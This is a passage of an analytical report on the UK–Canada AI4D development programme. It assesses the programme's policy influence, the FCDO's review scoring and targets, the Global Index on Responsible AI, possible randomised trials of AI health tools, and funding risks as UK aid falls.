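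These partners had access to several governments. According to FCDO, AI4D grantees helped draft the AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and the African Union's continental strategy. The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, three months after AI4D's second phase began, so much of the groundwork must date from the first phase. Relationships of this kind take years to build, and the Asian Observatory has three years to build them.

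The African partners also needed more coordination than the funders first provided. AI4D later paid the African Observatory to work with Niyel to coordinate the hubs' dealings with different countries. In Asia, one team handles both the research and the advice, which should avoid some of these problems.

### Whether consultation amounts to influence

The FCDO's review is imprecise about the grantees' role in AI policy. It first describes them as "consulted" on AI policies, and two sentences later as having "contributed to drafting" the strategies. Being consulted can mean attending one workshop, which is much less than writing a strategy's chapter on data protection. A government can also consult an expert and then ignore her advice. It may only want her name on the list of contributors, or a donor may expect it to hold consultations.

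The FCDO says governments sought out the grantees because of the quality of their research, and that these requests show growing credibility with policymakers. The claim has some merit, since officials have limited time and little reason to return to an adviser who wasted it. Grantees have also helped Senegal, Benin and Ghana carry out their strategies. This is better evidence of influence than a place at a drafting workshop, because a government has to keep working with the adviser after the publicity is over.

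Credibility is one possible explanation, but funding is another. In Ghana, the head of an AI4D laboratory contributed to the national strategy, and the FCDO's regional office gave the laboratory separate funding for more policy work. The office may have recognised a good adviser, or British money may have helped create the demand that the FCDO then recorded as a success. Even with British funding, a Ghanaian professor is likely to understand Ghana better than a consultant from London, which is the strongest argument for AI4D's approach.

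A better test would follow one recommendation. Suppose the Asian Observatory advises a ministry to require public reporting of serious AI failures. A researcher could check whether the idea was in the draft policy before the advice, whether it stayed in the final text, and whether other advisers had also proposed it, then ask officials why they kept it. This takes a few days for each policy and can become impossible if nobody saves the early drafts.

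Influencing the wording of a policy may change little. Pakistan's cabinet approved its AI policy, which anyone who helped write it could count as a success, but more than a year later there was no public record that the council responsible for carrying it out had met. The Observatory's plan to concentrate on policy work in its second and third years therefore makes sense only if it keeps working with a few governments after they publish their strategies.

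### AI4D's other projects in Asia

The Observatory is one of several Asian projects. IDRC's *AI4D labs coordination hub for Asia* has a budget almost as large as the Observatory's, at CAD2.9 million over three years. It will set up three research laboratories and a regional hub that passes on grants, sets shared research priorities and collects the results. A competition will select the laboratories, which will receive most of the money. Even if they received all of it, they would average less than CAD1 million each over the three years.

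AI4D (2021) called for its African laboratories to be dedicated research facilities within public universities, where staff from several disciplines would both teach and do research. The funders set up laboratories in many African countries and later paid the one in Ghana to coordinate them, whereas the Asian project includes a coordinator from the start. The Asian project could also provide the Observatory with people who can test whether a model works in Nepali or whether a government's chatbot gives safe advice, skills that a policy team lacks.

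IDRC's *Catalyzing Inclusive AI Research Network* is a smaller project, with CAD500,000 over two years to study how AI affects gender equality in South and Southeast Asia. IDRC gives the example of recruitment software that marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned a women's college. The network's researchers want to influence national and regional rules. The Observatory has also promised to include women's priorities, so the two teams could share interviews and avoid approaching the same officials separately.

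The Observatory, the laboratories and the gender network share about CAD6.4 million, and the Observatory gets slightly less than half. AI4D also supports a South Asian network on sexual, reproductive and maternal health. In March 2025, the network's researchers published an article on what helps health workers in poorer countries use AI and what hinders them. The Observatory will need this kind of practical evidence for its first maps.

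## Measuring whether the programme works

The FCDO judges AI4D against a theory of change, a written account of how its grants are supposed to improve people's lives. In AI4D's first annual review, of April 2025, FCDO staff list six outputs that the grants should produce:

1. Researchers gain the skills and opportunities to put their evidence in front of policymakers.
2. Researchers produce good evidence on AI governance and on the social effects of AI.
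3. Local teams build datasets that other people can find and use.
4. Laboratories and networks train people to develop responsible AI.
5. Innovators make AI tools for problems in areas such as health, farming and education.
6. Tools that have proved their worth get help to reach more people.

These outputs are meant to help governments pass better AI policies and useful AI tools reach scale. The FCDO measures the first outcome by counting the countries in Africa and Asia that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. For the second, it counts the tools that have scaled up, the people they reach and the extra funding they attract.

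The FCDO also lists ten assumptions. The most important for the first outcome is that policies based on local evidence will make AI more responsible in practice. This assumption fails if a government publishes a good policy but doesn't implement it, as Pakistan's record suggests can happen. The second outcome depends on AI being able to solve long-standing social and economic problems. A chatbot can tell a pregnant woman to go to a clinic, but she still needs transport and a midwife there. A third assumption, that local leadership produces better results, is the reason for AI4D's approach. Testing it would require a comparison with similar projects run from abroad.

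Of the three projects announced in New Delhi, the Observatory belongs under the plan's first two outputs and the Languages Hub mostly under the third. None of the six outputs covers computing power, although AI4D now lists it on its website beside skills and data. Unless the FCDO has added a measure for it since 2025, the success or failure of the Cape Town computing cluster could have little direct effect on the programme's score.

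### How AI4D earned an A+

The FCDO gave the programme an overall A+ for its first year. A second review was due around April 2026. The FCDO's spending rulebook, the *Programme Operating Framework* (2026), allows a team to defer one review by up to three months. In September 2026, ICTworks reported that the latest published review had scored A+ and gave the same budget figures as in 2025, so it was probably describing the first review.

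An A+ is the second-highest of five grades. According to *Reviewing and Scoring Projects* (2011) by DFID, the aid department that later merged into the FCDO, an A means that a project met expectations. An A+ means that it moderately exceeded them, and an A++ that it substantially exceeded them. A B means that it fell moderately short, and a C that it fell substantially short.

Each output also has a weight. DFID's *Portfolio Quality Index (PQI)*, a method note from 2016, converts the grades into points: 150 for A++, 125 for A+, 100 for A, 75 for B and 50 for C. The overall score is:

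Programme score = sum of (output weight × points for its grade)

| Output | Weight | Grade | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Influence on policy | 23% | A++ | 34.50 |
| 2. Research | 23% | A+ | 28.75 |
| 3. Data | 13% | A+ | 16.25 |
| 4. Laboratories and skills | 23% | A+ | 28.75 |
| 5. Innovation | 18% | A+ | 22.50 |
| 6. Scaling | 0% | Not scored | 0 |
| Total | 100% | A+ | 130.75 |

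Any total from 112.6 to 137.5 counts as an A+. The FCDO did not publish a total for AI4D and may have changed how it calculates totals since 2016, but the old method gives the same grade. In April 2016, the budget-weighted average for DFID's 1,165 projects was 103.0. AI4D did much better than that, at least against its own targets.

It had 13 output targets for the year, exceeded ten and exactly met the other three.

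| Measure | Target | Result | FCDO's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers involved in research | 20 | 66 | Substantially exceeded |
| Publications for policymakers | 9 | 13 | Substantially exceeded |
| Engagements with senior policymakers | 22 | 22 | Met |
| Events supported | 10 | 27 | Substantially exceeded |
| Requests for African institutions' expertise, or citations of it | 20 | 67 | Substantially exceeded |
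| Policies or regulations informed by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 | Met |
| Working papers and conference papers | 10 | 19 | Substantially exceeded |
| New or improved datasets | 3 | 6 | Moderately exceeded |
| Dataset downloads | 400 | 513 | Moderately exceeded |
| Laboratories and networks | 25 | 28 | Moderately exceeded |
| Students supported | 10 | 19 | Substantially exceeded |
| People trained or supported in gender, disability and inclusion | 85 | 85 | Met |
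| Health innovations | 47 | 57 | Substantially exceeded |

The FCDO's verdicts don't follow a fixed percentage. It called doubling the target for datasets a moderate success, but beating the target for health innovations by 21% a substantial one. The grades are sometimes stricter than the verdicts. The FCDO said that grantees had substantially exceeded the single targets for research and for innovation, which is its definition of an A++, but it gave each an A+. Two more A++ grades would have raised the total to 141 and the whole programme to an A++.

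Some of the counts show less than they seem to. The figure of 66 is for "instances" of policymakers taking part, so an official who attended three workshops may be counted three times. The FCDO describes 22 laboratories and networks, or 25 with the three policy hubs, and doesn't identify the rest of the 28. Two of the laboratories, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, had not yet opened. All 513 downloads were of datasets from one laboratory in Ghana, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the data.

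The 57 health innovations came mainly through networks that IDRC was already funding. AI4D's money may have kept many of them going, which is useful, but it would be misleading to count them as 57 new inventions in a year. The FCDO had set no targets for tools in farming, education, climate or inclusion, where it recorded two in total, so the whole innovation grade depended on health.

The quality of the 19 papers had no effect on the research grade either. IDRC has a method called Research Quality Plus, which rates a study's rigour, usefulness and fit with local conditions, but it had not yet applied the method to AI4D because most of the papers came out late in the year.

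### Low targets and exact ones

The FCDO concluded that some targets had been too low and recommended more realistic ones. Beating a low target is weaker evidence of success than beating a demanding one. The targets were hard to set because FCDO staff had little information in the first year, and nobody can predict precisely how many papers a new network will publish.

The scoring system gives managers a reason to set cautious targets. DFID introduced it after finding that reviewers thought only 15% of its projects were likely to achieve everything they had promised. The department suspected that some teams were setting their targets too high and told them to promise the results they expected. That makes plans more realistic, but a team that expects 20 papers and promises ten will also score better than one that promises 25 and delivers 22. Under current rules, repeated B grades can lead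 to a formal improvement plan. In the same rulebook, the FCDO warns that a well-managed programme that misses its targets can be worth more than one that beats unambitious ones.

Five results matched their targets exactly, counting two that belong to the outcomes:

- 22 engagements with senior policymakers
- 11 policies informed by AI4D's evidence
- 85 people trained or supported in inclusion
- 1,100 people reached by AI tools
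- £950,000 of extra funding for AI4D-supported innovations

An exact match is less suspicious when the organiser controls the number, as when it has 85 training places and fills them all. AI4D had much less control over how many policies governments would base on its evidence or how much money other donors would give. The FCDO mentions one large grant, €1.03 million from the French embassy in Ghana to the Ghanaian laboratory. Such a grant would have been very hard to forecast to the nearest £50,000.

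The review contains a likely explanation for the last two figures. The FCDO says that it set no outcome targets for the first year and recorded starting points instead. A few paragraphs later, it reports that AI4D met its targets of 1,100 people and £950,000. The 1,100 target is split into 550 men and 550 women, though the FCDO had no data on the sex of the people reached. Somebody probably entered the starting figures as both target and result, in which case "met" is not evidence of progress on either measure.

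That explanation doesn't cover the 11 policies. The FCDO originally counted policies informed by AI4D as an outcome, along with requests for African institutions' expertise. It moved both measures into the first output during the year because, it said, AI4D's money contributed strongly to them. If it also revised the target then, the team may already have known the result. This is a guess. The programme's results framework might have settled it, but had not yet been published. The move probably didn't change the grade, because three of the output's other four results were far above target.

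The FCDO's programme lead and programme manager led the review, and the same team's portfolio lead checked it. They know AI4D better than an outsider would, but they have an interest in its success. The 2026 rulebook requires sign-off by someone who wasn't involved in the review, though that person would still mostly be checking numbers that grantees had reported about themselves.

### What had reached people by 2025

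AI4D's annual reviews score only outputs. The final review will be the first to score outcomes, such as whether the programme improved policies or spread useful tools. It is due within three months of the programme's end in March 2029, so it could come as late as June 2029.

In the first year, the FCDO counted one scaled innovation, Jacaranda Health's PROMPTS, and 1,100 beneficiaries. Both results came from the first phase. The beneficiaries had used tools, mostly chatbots, from an African network on sexual, reproductive and maternal health. One tool, BESHTE, gives young Kenyans information about HIV in English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang, and had reached 500 students at schools and universities. The total evidently leaves out PROMPTS users, so it undercounts the people AI4D's grantees serve.

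The FCDO also uses "scaled" loosely. It says a South African project "successfully scaled" an air-quality network by installing 30 sensors, with 120 more planned, but it doesn't count the network among its scaled innovations. Leaving it out seems right, because 30 sensors amount to a good pilot. A published threshold, such as a number of regular users or a government paying for the service itself, would prevent this confusion.

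The programme replied that this was a year for setting up and that staff hadn't expected any new tool to scale up. That is fair, because a laboratory that hires its first researchers in January can't have a tool in national use by March, and a funder that demanded one would get rushed work.

In their case for continuing the programme, FCDO staff list "the successful scaling of responsible AI innovations" among the targets that AI4D had met, but elsewhere in the same review they say that no new tool was ready. They also cite the first edition of the Global Index, which came out two months into the second phase and was largely paid for by earlier funding. The set-up work was a good enough reason to continue without these claims.

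There is some evidence that the people running the programme learn from their mistakes. An outside firm, Genesis Analytics, evaluated the first phase, and IDRC then redesigned its innovation networks to do more research as well as build tools. When few women with disabilities applied for a scholarship, a grantee redesigned the call for applications. Such changes make later results more likely, even though they don't raise a score.

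### Scoring countries on responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI is meant to show whether AI4D has improved policy. The Global Center on AI Governance, which also runs AI4D's African Observatory, compiles it. The second edition came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*.

The Global Center on AI Governance describes the method in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, its press release for the new edition. The Center turned international commitments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, into a list of things that a researcher can look for in any country. It then hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence on laws and policies, the work of civil society, and wider conditions that help or hinder responsible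 AI. The topics include children's rights, workers' rights, safety and the government's own use of AI. The result was more than 68,000 data points for the period from November 2023 to September 2025. The Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) had given a figure of more than 100,000, which may have included material that the Center later merged or dropped.

The average country scored about 35 out of 100. Norway came top with 74.66, and Nigeria led Africa with 45.93.

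| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55 | 27 |
| Topics covered by national frameworks, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Topics covered, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of frameworks that are non-binding | 42% | 78% |

The Center emphasises that coverage grew by 88% in the Global South and 35% in the Global North. But richer countries added an average of 2.9 topics, compared with 2.2 in poorer ones, so the gap between the two groups widened. Most of the new policies in poorer countries are voluntary. There was evidence that governments were carrying out their frameworks in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South.

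Africa had the lowest average of any region, at 22. There was evidence that governments there had carried out policies on jobs and skills in about 66% of cases, compared with about 20% for policies on ethics and sustainability. This is plausible, because training courses are easier to launch than regulators and few people object to the courses.

Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses. A citizen who loses a benefit because of a faulty AI system may therefore never learn that one was involved. The researchers also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. In Africa, the Center reports AI uses with unacceptable risks in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, three countries where AI4D's grantees had contributed to national strategies.

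### Why a higher score may not be AI4D's doing

The FCDO expected to report progress on the Index in its 2026/27 review. Before reporting that countries have improved, it will need to check that the two editions are comparable. The second distinguishes more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out, so a country could pass several good policies and still score lower. The headline figures may not be comparable either. In the first edition, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found national AI strategies in 39% of countries. In the second, 54% had "a national AI policy or equivalent framework", which may be a broader category.

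The measure also counts every improvement equally, whether a country gains half a point or 20. Because the score includes civil society and general conditions, it could rise without any change in government policy.

A larger problem is working out what would have happened without AI4D. Interest in AI policy was growing almost everywhere, and UNESCO, the African Union, the World Bank and many companies were advising governments. Suppose scores rise an average of eight points in countries where AI4D operates and six points in similar countries where it doesn't. At most, two of the eight points could plausibly be due to the programme. Even that would overstate its effect if the funders chose countries whose governments were already keen on AI policy, since those countries would probably have improved faster anyway.

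Six African countries scored above the global average in the second edition: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. AI4D had set up or planned laboratories in 11 African countries, but only three of those, Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana, scored above the average. South Africa, where AI4D has funded a policy hub and several research projects, did not. Egypt and Morocco were above the average without an AI4D laboratory. The scores show where countries stand rather than how much they have improved, so they don't show that AI4D has failed, but they don't suggest that its presence guarantees a high score either.

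The timing of the study makes it even harder to assign credit. The researchers looked at evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The second phase began five months into that period, and many of its grants were still new at the end. Some of the policies the researchers counted must have come more from the first phase than the second, or from the work of people unconnected with AI4D.

The Center also has a conflict of interest, because AI4D pays it to compile the Index and pays it separately, through the African Observatory, to help African governments improve their policies. If the Center's advice works, those governments' scores on its own Index should rise. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* calls the Index "independent", which overstates its independence, because AI4D funds the Index and uses it to judge its own programme.

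The results give no sign that the Center has favoured its funders or clients. It ranked Africa last, left its home country out of the region's top five and criticised three governments with close links to AI4D. It offers country-level data for anyone to check. The FCDO could reduce the risk of bias by asking researchers with no AI4D grant to recheck a sample of countries, and by reporting alongside the scores which laws changed.

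### What a trial can add

Annual reviews and the Index are forms of monitoring, which tracks whether a programme is doing what it planned. Evaluation examines whether the programme caused a change, and why. In its evaluation strategy, the FCDO (2026) admits that it has left evaluation to the discretion of each programme's team. It also says that teams often cut monitoring and evaluation when aid budgets shrank. The department now wants to commission some evaluations centrally, in its priority areas.

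Evaluations can change how the FCDO spends money. In 2025, it evaluated a £54 million group of health research programmes. The evaluators found valuable research and strong partnerships, but governments' use of the findings varied, and contact with national decision-makers was inconsistent. The FCDO cut the budget and kept the programmes whose findings were most likely to be used. AI4D also funds research meant to influence governments, and a similar evaluation of its policy work would be more informative than another count of workshops.

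AI4D's main effort to measure whether AI tools work is the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. Its two lead organisations are J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, and IDinsight, which advises governments and charities on evidence. The alliance's £2.75 million is part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, according to J-PAL (2025). The UK government puts the FCDO's share at £1 million, just under 2% of its budget for AI4D.

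IDRC's *Evaluating artificial intelligence for development use cases* describes an IDRC grant of CAD1.37 million over 40 months, apparently for the same work. At CAD1.75 to the pound this is about £780,000, less than the FCDO's contribution alone, so the alliance must also receive money through other routes. If the 40 months began around the launch in October 2025, they will end in early 2029, just before AI4D closes. Results from the first trials will be needed well before then to influence which tools the programme expands.

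In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets a tool first and who continues without it. With enough people, the two groups should be alike in every other respect, so the tool probably caused any later difference between them. A before-and-after comparison can't establish this. If more women attend antenatal clinics after a chatbot opens, the cause might be the chatbot, a new road or the end of a nurses' strike.

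Good trials of modest effects need many people. Suppose a messaging service aims to raise the share of pregnant women who make all their recommended clinic visits from 60% to 65%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of women in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,466

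The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second measures how much individual results vary, and the third is the size of the effect. Detecting a rise in attendance to 70% would take only about 353 women in each group, because doubling the effect cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter.

In practice, researchers would probably assign whole clinics, since women at the same clinic talk to each other and share the same staff. That makes each extra woman from one clinic less informative. With 50 women per clinic and a typical small degree of similarity between them (a correlation of 0.02), the required sample almost doubles:

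1,466 × (1 + 49 × 0.02) ≈ 2,900 women in each group

The trial would then need almost 60 clinics in each group and 5,800 women in all. If a trial of this size cost £250,000, the alliance's £2.75 million would pay for 11 and leave nothing for training local researchers or sharing results. It would make sense to start with tools that are cheap to expand and already have many users, since a wrong decision about them would affect the most people.

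### Testing PROMPTS and other AI tools

PROMPTS would be an obvious candidate for the alliance, because it is the only tool the FCDO counts as scaled and because IDRC was planning to take it to more countries. The FCDO review cites case studies by the consultancy Caribou Digital, based on interviews with eight organisations, including Jacaranda Health. Interviews can show how staff use a tool and what goes wrong, but not how many mothers or babies are healthier because of it.

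PROMPTS sends mothers advice by text message and uses AI to sort their questions so that staff can answer the urgent ones first. A trial comparing mothers who have the service with mothers who don't would measure the combined effect of the messages, the staff and the AI. To isolate the effect of the AI, researchers could give everyone the service but use AI to sort questions only at some randomly chosen sites, while staff at the others answered them in order of arrival. Health ministries would care most about the first comparison, but AI4D also needs the second, because a text-message service without AI might provide most of the benefit for less money.

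Errors in sorting matter too. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages are urgent, and the software classifies both urgent and ordinary messages correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 95 urgent messages and 495 ordinary ones, so only 16% of the 590 messages on the priority list would be urgent. Reading 590 messages is still much quicker than reading 10,000, but five women in danger would be in the slower queue. A trial should record how long those women wait, since the average could be good even if they were harmed.

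Expansion to a new country is a good opportunity to run such a trial. Jacaranda Health couldn't start everywhere on the same day, so a lottery could decide which districts went first, and researchers could compare them with districts still waiting. Everyone would get the service eventually. IDRC planned to study the expansion as it happened, which would allow this design, but only if the researchers were involved before anyone chose the districts.

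Other AI4D tools are at an earlier stage and need different tests. A team in Ghana trained a model on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to tell species apart, with a reported success rate of 92%. The next step is to try it on new recordings from a noisy village. After that, researchers could test whether health officers with the tool choose better places to spray, and only then whether fewer people catch malaria. A large trial now would be premature, because researchers couldn't tell from a disappointing result which step had failed.

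Trials are a poor fit for the three New Delhi projects as a whole. Nobody can randomly assign AI laws to enough countries, and there is only one Cape Town cluster. A trial could test a health service built with the Languages Hub's data, or a lottery for spare time on the cluster could show what access does for a researcher's work. For the rest, a few results that outsiders can observe would be more useful than another A+:

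- **Observatory:** By early 2029, at least one government has adopted a rule that the Observatory recommended before it appeared in any official draft. A year later, the office responsible for the rule has staff and a budget.
- **Languages Hub:** Models trained on the new data make fewer errors than the best existing models, on speakers and dialects that the developers didn't use for training. At least some of the resulting services still have regular users six months after their grants end.
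- **Compute Initiative:** The cluster opens by March 2027, and by its third year researchers outside the University of Cape Town use at least half of the GPU-hours. The university publishes waiting times and the hours that each institution receives.

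## Keeping the projects running as UK aid falls

Funding for all three New Delhi projects runs out at about the same time. The Observatory's grant ends in early 2029, the Gates Foundation's grant to the Masakhane Research Foundation ends around January 2029, and AI4D closes on 31 March 2029, the last day covered by the FCDO's published spending plans. AI4D's final review, the first to score outcomes, could come three months later, so the funders may have to decide on renewal before they see it.

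### The aid budget to 2029

In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut official development assistance (ODA) from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. Bond's *ODA allocations for 2026 onwards show the grim reality of UK aid* (2026) calls this the steepest cut in the G7. According to *UK aid spending to 2029*, by Britain's official aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, total aid will fall from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027/28. Around a fifth of the 2027/28 total is likely to be spent on supporting refugees in Britain, which counts as aid under international rules.

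On 19 March, a month after the summit, the FCDO set out how it would divide its own share of UK aid in a statement to Parliament, *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026). It published the figures for individual countries in July, in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

| FCDO aid, £ million | 2025/26 (spent) | 2026/27 (plan) | 2027/28 (plan) | 2028/29 (plan) |
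|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 8,720 | 6,071 | 5,484 | 6,163 |
| Africa | 1,447 | 818 | 728 | 676 |
| Kenya | 66.9 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| Ghana | 10.4 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| South Africa | 14.6 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Global Tech | 39.1 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 23.7 |
| Research and Analysis | 418.0 | 306.6 | 229.3 | 229.3 |

Direct aid to Africa falls by 53% over the three years. Ministers reply that Britain also gives to the World Bank and the African Development Bank, and that Africa's share of total aid should hold steady once those contributions are counted. That may be true, but the banks mostly finance governments, so a university laboratory in Kumasi can't expect them to replace a lost British grant.

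The FCDO manages AI4D centrally, so a cut to Kenya's budget doesn't automatically reduce AI4D's grants there, but it does remove a possible second source of money. For example, the FCDO's office in Ghana has been paying the AI4D laboratory there for extra policy work out of a country budget that is about to halve.

### Whether AI4D's money is safe

The Global Tech line in the table comes to about £70 million over three years. Wayan Vota, a co-founder of ICTworks, could not confirm that this line includes AI4D, although it looks like the obvious place for an AI programme (*FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, 2026). He points out that AI4D's funding could also come from Research and Analysis, and that the FCDO hasn't published a list of the programmes each line covers.

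It matters which line funds AI4D because the two differ so much in size. AI4D needs about £11.6 million a year to spend its remaining budget, or £35 million over the three years. That is half of the Global Tech line but less than 5% of Research and Analysis. Protecting AI4D within Global Tech would mean deep cuts to almost everything else, while in Research and Analysis it would be one small programme among many, in a budget due to fall by 45% by 2027/28.

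AI4D seems more likely to be funded under Research and Analysis. FCDO's *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026* (2026), published in May, describes a research portfolio of up to £1 billion by 2030. One of its priorities is investment in "policy research, talent, data and computing infrastructure", which closely matches AI4D's own activities. However, the passage doesn't name AI4D, so it doesn't confirm funding for it.

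The government also has not said whether it will protect AI4D's money to March 2029 or cut it. In its March assessment of how the cuts would affect different groups of people, the FCDO (2026) said it had not made most decisions on individual programmes and promised to confirm them on its Development Tracker website. The site lists AI4D as in "Implementation", which means only that the programme is running. According to the July accounts, the department had largely agreed its central spending for 2026/27 but had not finished allocating money for later years. AI4D's budget is therefore probably firmer for the current year than for the next two, when Cape Town will be running its cluster and the Observatory will be advising governments.

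### A new government and another AI programme

Keir Starmer's government left office five months after the New Delhi announcement. On 16 July 2026 it published FCDO's *The UK's modern development approach* (2026), a policy paper that now carries a banner dating the Starmer government to "2024 to 2026". Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister days later. Kirsty McNeill took over the development brief from Jenny Chapman but, unlike Chapman, did not have the right to attend cabinet.

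According to Vota, the July paper names humanitarian relief, health, and climate and nature as the spending priorities, with economic development underpinning them. The FCDO's March statement gives the same list. Digital technology isn't on the list, though AI4D could fit under health or economic development. AI4D also suits the four "shifts" in how the government says it wants to work: investing instead of donating, strengthening systems instead of running services, offering expertise instead of grants, and backing local solutions. A laboratory that trains Ghanaian researchers arguably fits at least two of these.

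The new minister, McNeill, told MPs on 15 September that the March allocations would not be reopened, Vota (2026) reports in *FCDO Answered 78 Questions. ICT4D Came Up Zero Times*. It was her first appearance before Parliament's International Development Committee. Nick Dyer, the FCDO's most senior official, said that the department had halved its research programme and closed some centrally managed programmes. Vota doesn't report him naming AI4D among them.

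The FCDO has started a second AI programme. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* says the programme builds on AI4D and belongs to the research portfolio. It will test whether AI can speed up research on weather forecasting, crops and medicines. The programme's official record, *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs*, describes three to five projects with "small, targeted catalytic funding". Neither document describes any funding for the three New Delhi projects. The new programme suggests that ministers still favour AI, but it may compete with AI4D for the same shrinking budget.

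### What happened when USAID left

AI4D has already lost one funder without warning. USAID and the Gates Foundation were both helping to pay for the compute plans when the US government began dismantling USAID. In its April 2025 review, the FCDO mentions this only in passing, saying that USAID contributed "prior to its restructure".

The compute plans went ahead, and the University of Cape Town received its grant. It is unclear how much USAID had promised or who made up the difference. The cluster may have ended up smaller or later than the funders first intended.

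USAID left before anyone had bought the servers or hired the technicians, which helped a great deal because the remaining funders could revise the plan to fit what they had. If a funder withdrew in 2028, the project would already have a running machine, four employees and perhaps 300 users with half-finished work.

The handover went better when the FCDO replaced Sweden as main co-funder after the first phase. The FCDO reports that the three policy hubs moved across smoothly. Of the 34 projects in the first year of the second phase, 15 continued earlier work. IDRC stayed throughout, kept the contracts and knew the grantees. AI4D's best model for 2029 is a planned handover like this one, with one partner staying in place.

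The programme's theory of change assumes that AI's continued relevance will attract more money from funders and governments. USAID's exit shows the weakness in that assumption, because the agency closed for reasons unrelated to AI's relevance. ICAI reports that global aid fell by 23% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and that the five biggest donors have all announced cuts. Those donors include Germany and Japan, which are both AI4D partners.

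### Paying for the cluster after the grant

Cape Town will have the largest running costs. The university hasn't published them, but a rough estimate is possible for a cluster of 64 GPUs with $3 million of hardware.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing hardware | $3 million every five years | $600,000 |
| Technical staff | Four people at $40,000 each | $160,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 160 kilowatts all year, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $140,000 |
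| Total | | $900,000 |

The university's two ideas for funding the cluster are to use its normal computer replacement cycle and to charge companies. At the low rental price of $2.20 per GPU-hour, it would have to sell about 136,000 hours, or 30% of what the cluster can supply in a year, to cover staff and electricity. To pay for new hardware as well, it would have to sell 91%, leaving only 9% for the researchers the cluster is meant to serve. Rental prices will probably have fallen by 2029, which would raise both shares. Companies in Cape Town can also already rent from Cassava.

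Charges could therefore cover the running costs, but the university or a public funder would have to buy the next set of GPUs. British country aid won't pay for them, because the government is ending it for G20 members except Turkey, and South Africa's allocation reaches zero in 2028/29. That policy also makes it awkward for ministers to renew a large grant to a South African university. They could defend a renewal more easily if researchers from poorer countries were using much of the machine's computing time.

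African science councils could also help pay for the cluster. The FCDO, IDRC and South Africa's national research funder already support a scheme that helps more than 20 of these councils award research money. A council in Malawi or Zambia could buy GPU-hours for its own researchers, which would give the cluster an income and its users some power as customers. The councils have small budgets, so at best they might cover part of the running costs.

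### Looking after datasets and research networks

Storing the Languages Hub's data will be cheap. If grantees recorded 500 hours in each of 18 languages, the files would fill about one terabyte, which costs a few hundred dollars a year to keep online. But people will still have to correct transcripts, answer questions about the licence and remove the recordings of any speaker who withdraws consent. Test sets also need replacing once companies have trained their models on them.

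Masakhane's volunteers did work like this before any grant, and some would probably continue without one. But volunteers usually prefer building something new to fixing spelling errors in a five-year-old dataset. The Hub could set aside a small maintenance fund now, or ask universities to maintain the datasets for particular languages. Services built with the data are at greater risk of closing. The makers of a health chatbot that runs on donated cloud credits will have to pay for computing when the credits expire, so they need to find a ministry, clinic or company to fund it before then.

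The Observatory's four partners existed before the grant and should continue after it ends, but their joint work might not. Most of the value of comparing AI policies across Asia comes from repeating the survey, which shows whether countries' policies have changed. If the funding stops after three years, the public website could be left showing laws as they were in 2028, with no notice that it is out of date.

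Governments could pay for the Observatory's advice, though it might then hesitate to criticise them. The FCDO plans to keep a regional budget for Southeast Asia steady at £23.9 million a year, but most of its future research money will go to fragile countries in Africa and South and West Asia, a group that doesn't include Vietnam or the Philippines. If funds are short, the partners would do better to maintain one careful tracker of laws and their enforcement than to cover all six topics badly.

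Canada's IDRC is the funder most likely to stay. It already pays for AI4D's laboratories in Mali and Burkina Faso without British help. But its whole contribution to the second phase averages about £2.1 million a year, so if Britain leaves, IDRC would have to choose which projects to keep. That amount would roughly cover the Observatory and the Compute Initiative at their present cost, with nothing left for languages, laboratories or health.

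The British government says it will return to spending 0.7% of national income on aid when public finances allow. ICAI found no evidence in the spending figures of planning for that, and doesn't expect a return before 2029. Grantees should probably plan for less British money after March 2029, and perhaps none.

### Should shrinking aid pay for AI?

The FCDO's own forecasts are a strong argument for spending the money elsewhere. In its March assessment, the department says it will probably stop running health programmes in Malawi and Sierra Leone. In Malawi, it expects about 250,000 adolescents a year to lose access to modern contraception, and 20,000 children to be at risk of leaving school when free meals end. It is also cutting a reproductive health care programme in African countries by 30%, and now expects the programme to prevent 9,500 maternal deaths instead of 11,900.

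A computing cluster can look like a luxury beside cuts of this size. Malawi's annual allocation falls by £45 million, and AI4D's average yearly budget would restore about a quarter of that. Critics can also point out that Chapman told MPs the main purpose of aid is "alleviating poverty", according to UK Parliament's *UK Aid and Development Assistance in a Fracturing World*.

AI4D's £11.6 million is about 0.2% of the FCDO's aid budget for 2026/27, so closing it would barely affect the overall budget. Supporters could use this to defend AI4D, but they could defend any small programme the same way, good or bad, including contraceptives for a quarter of a million teenagers, which also don't cost very much.

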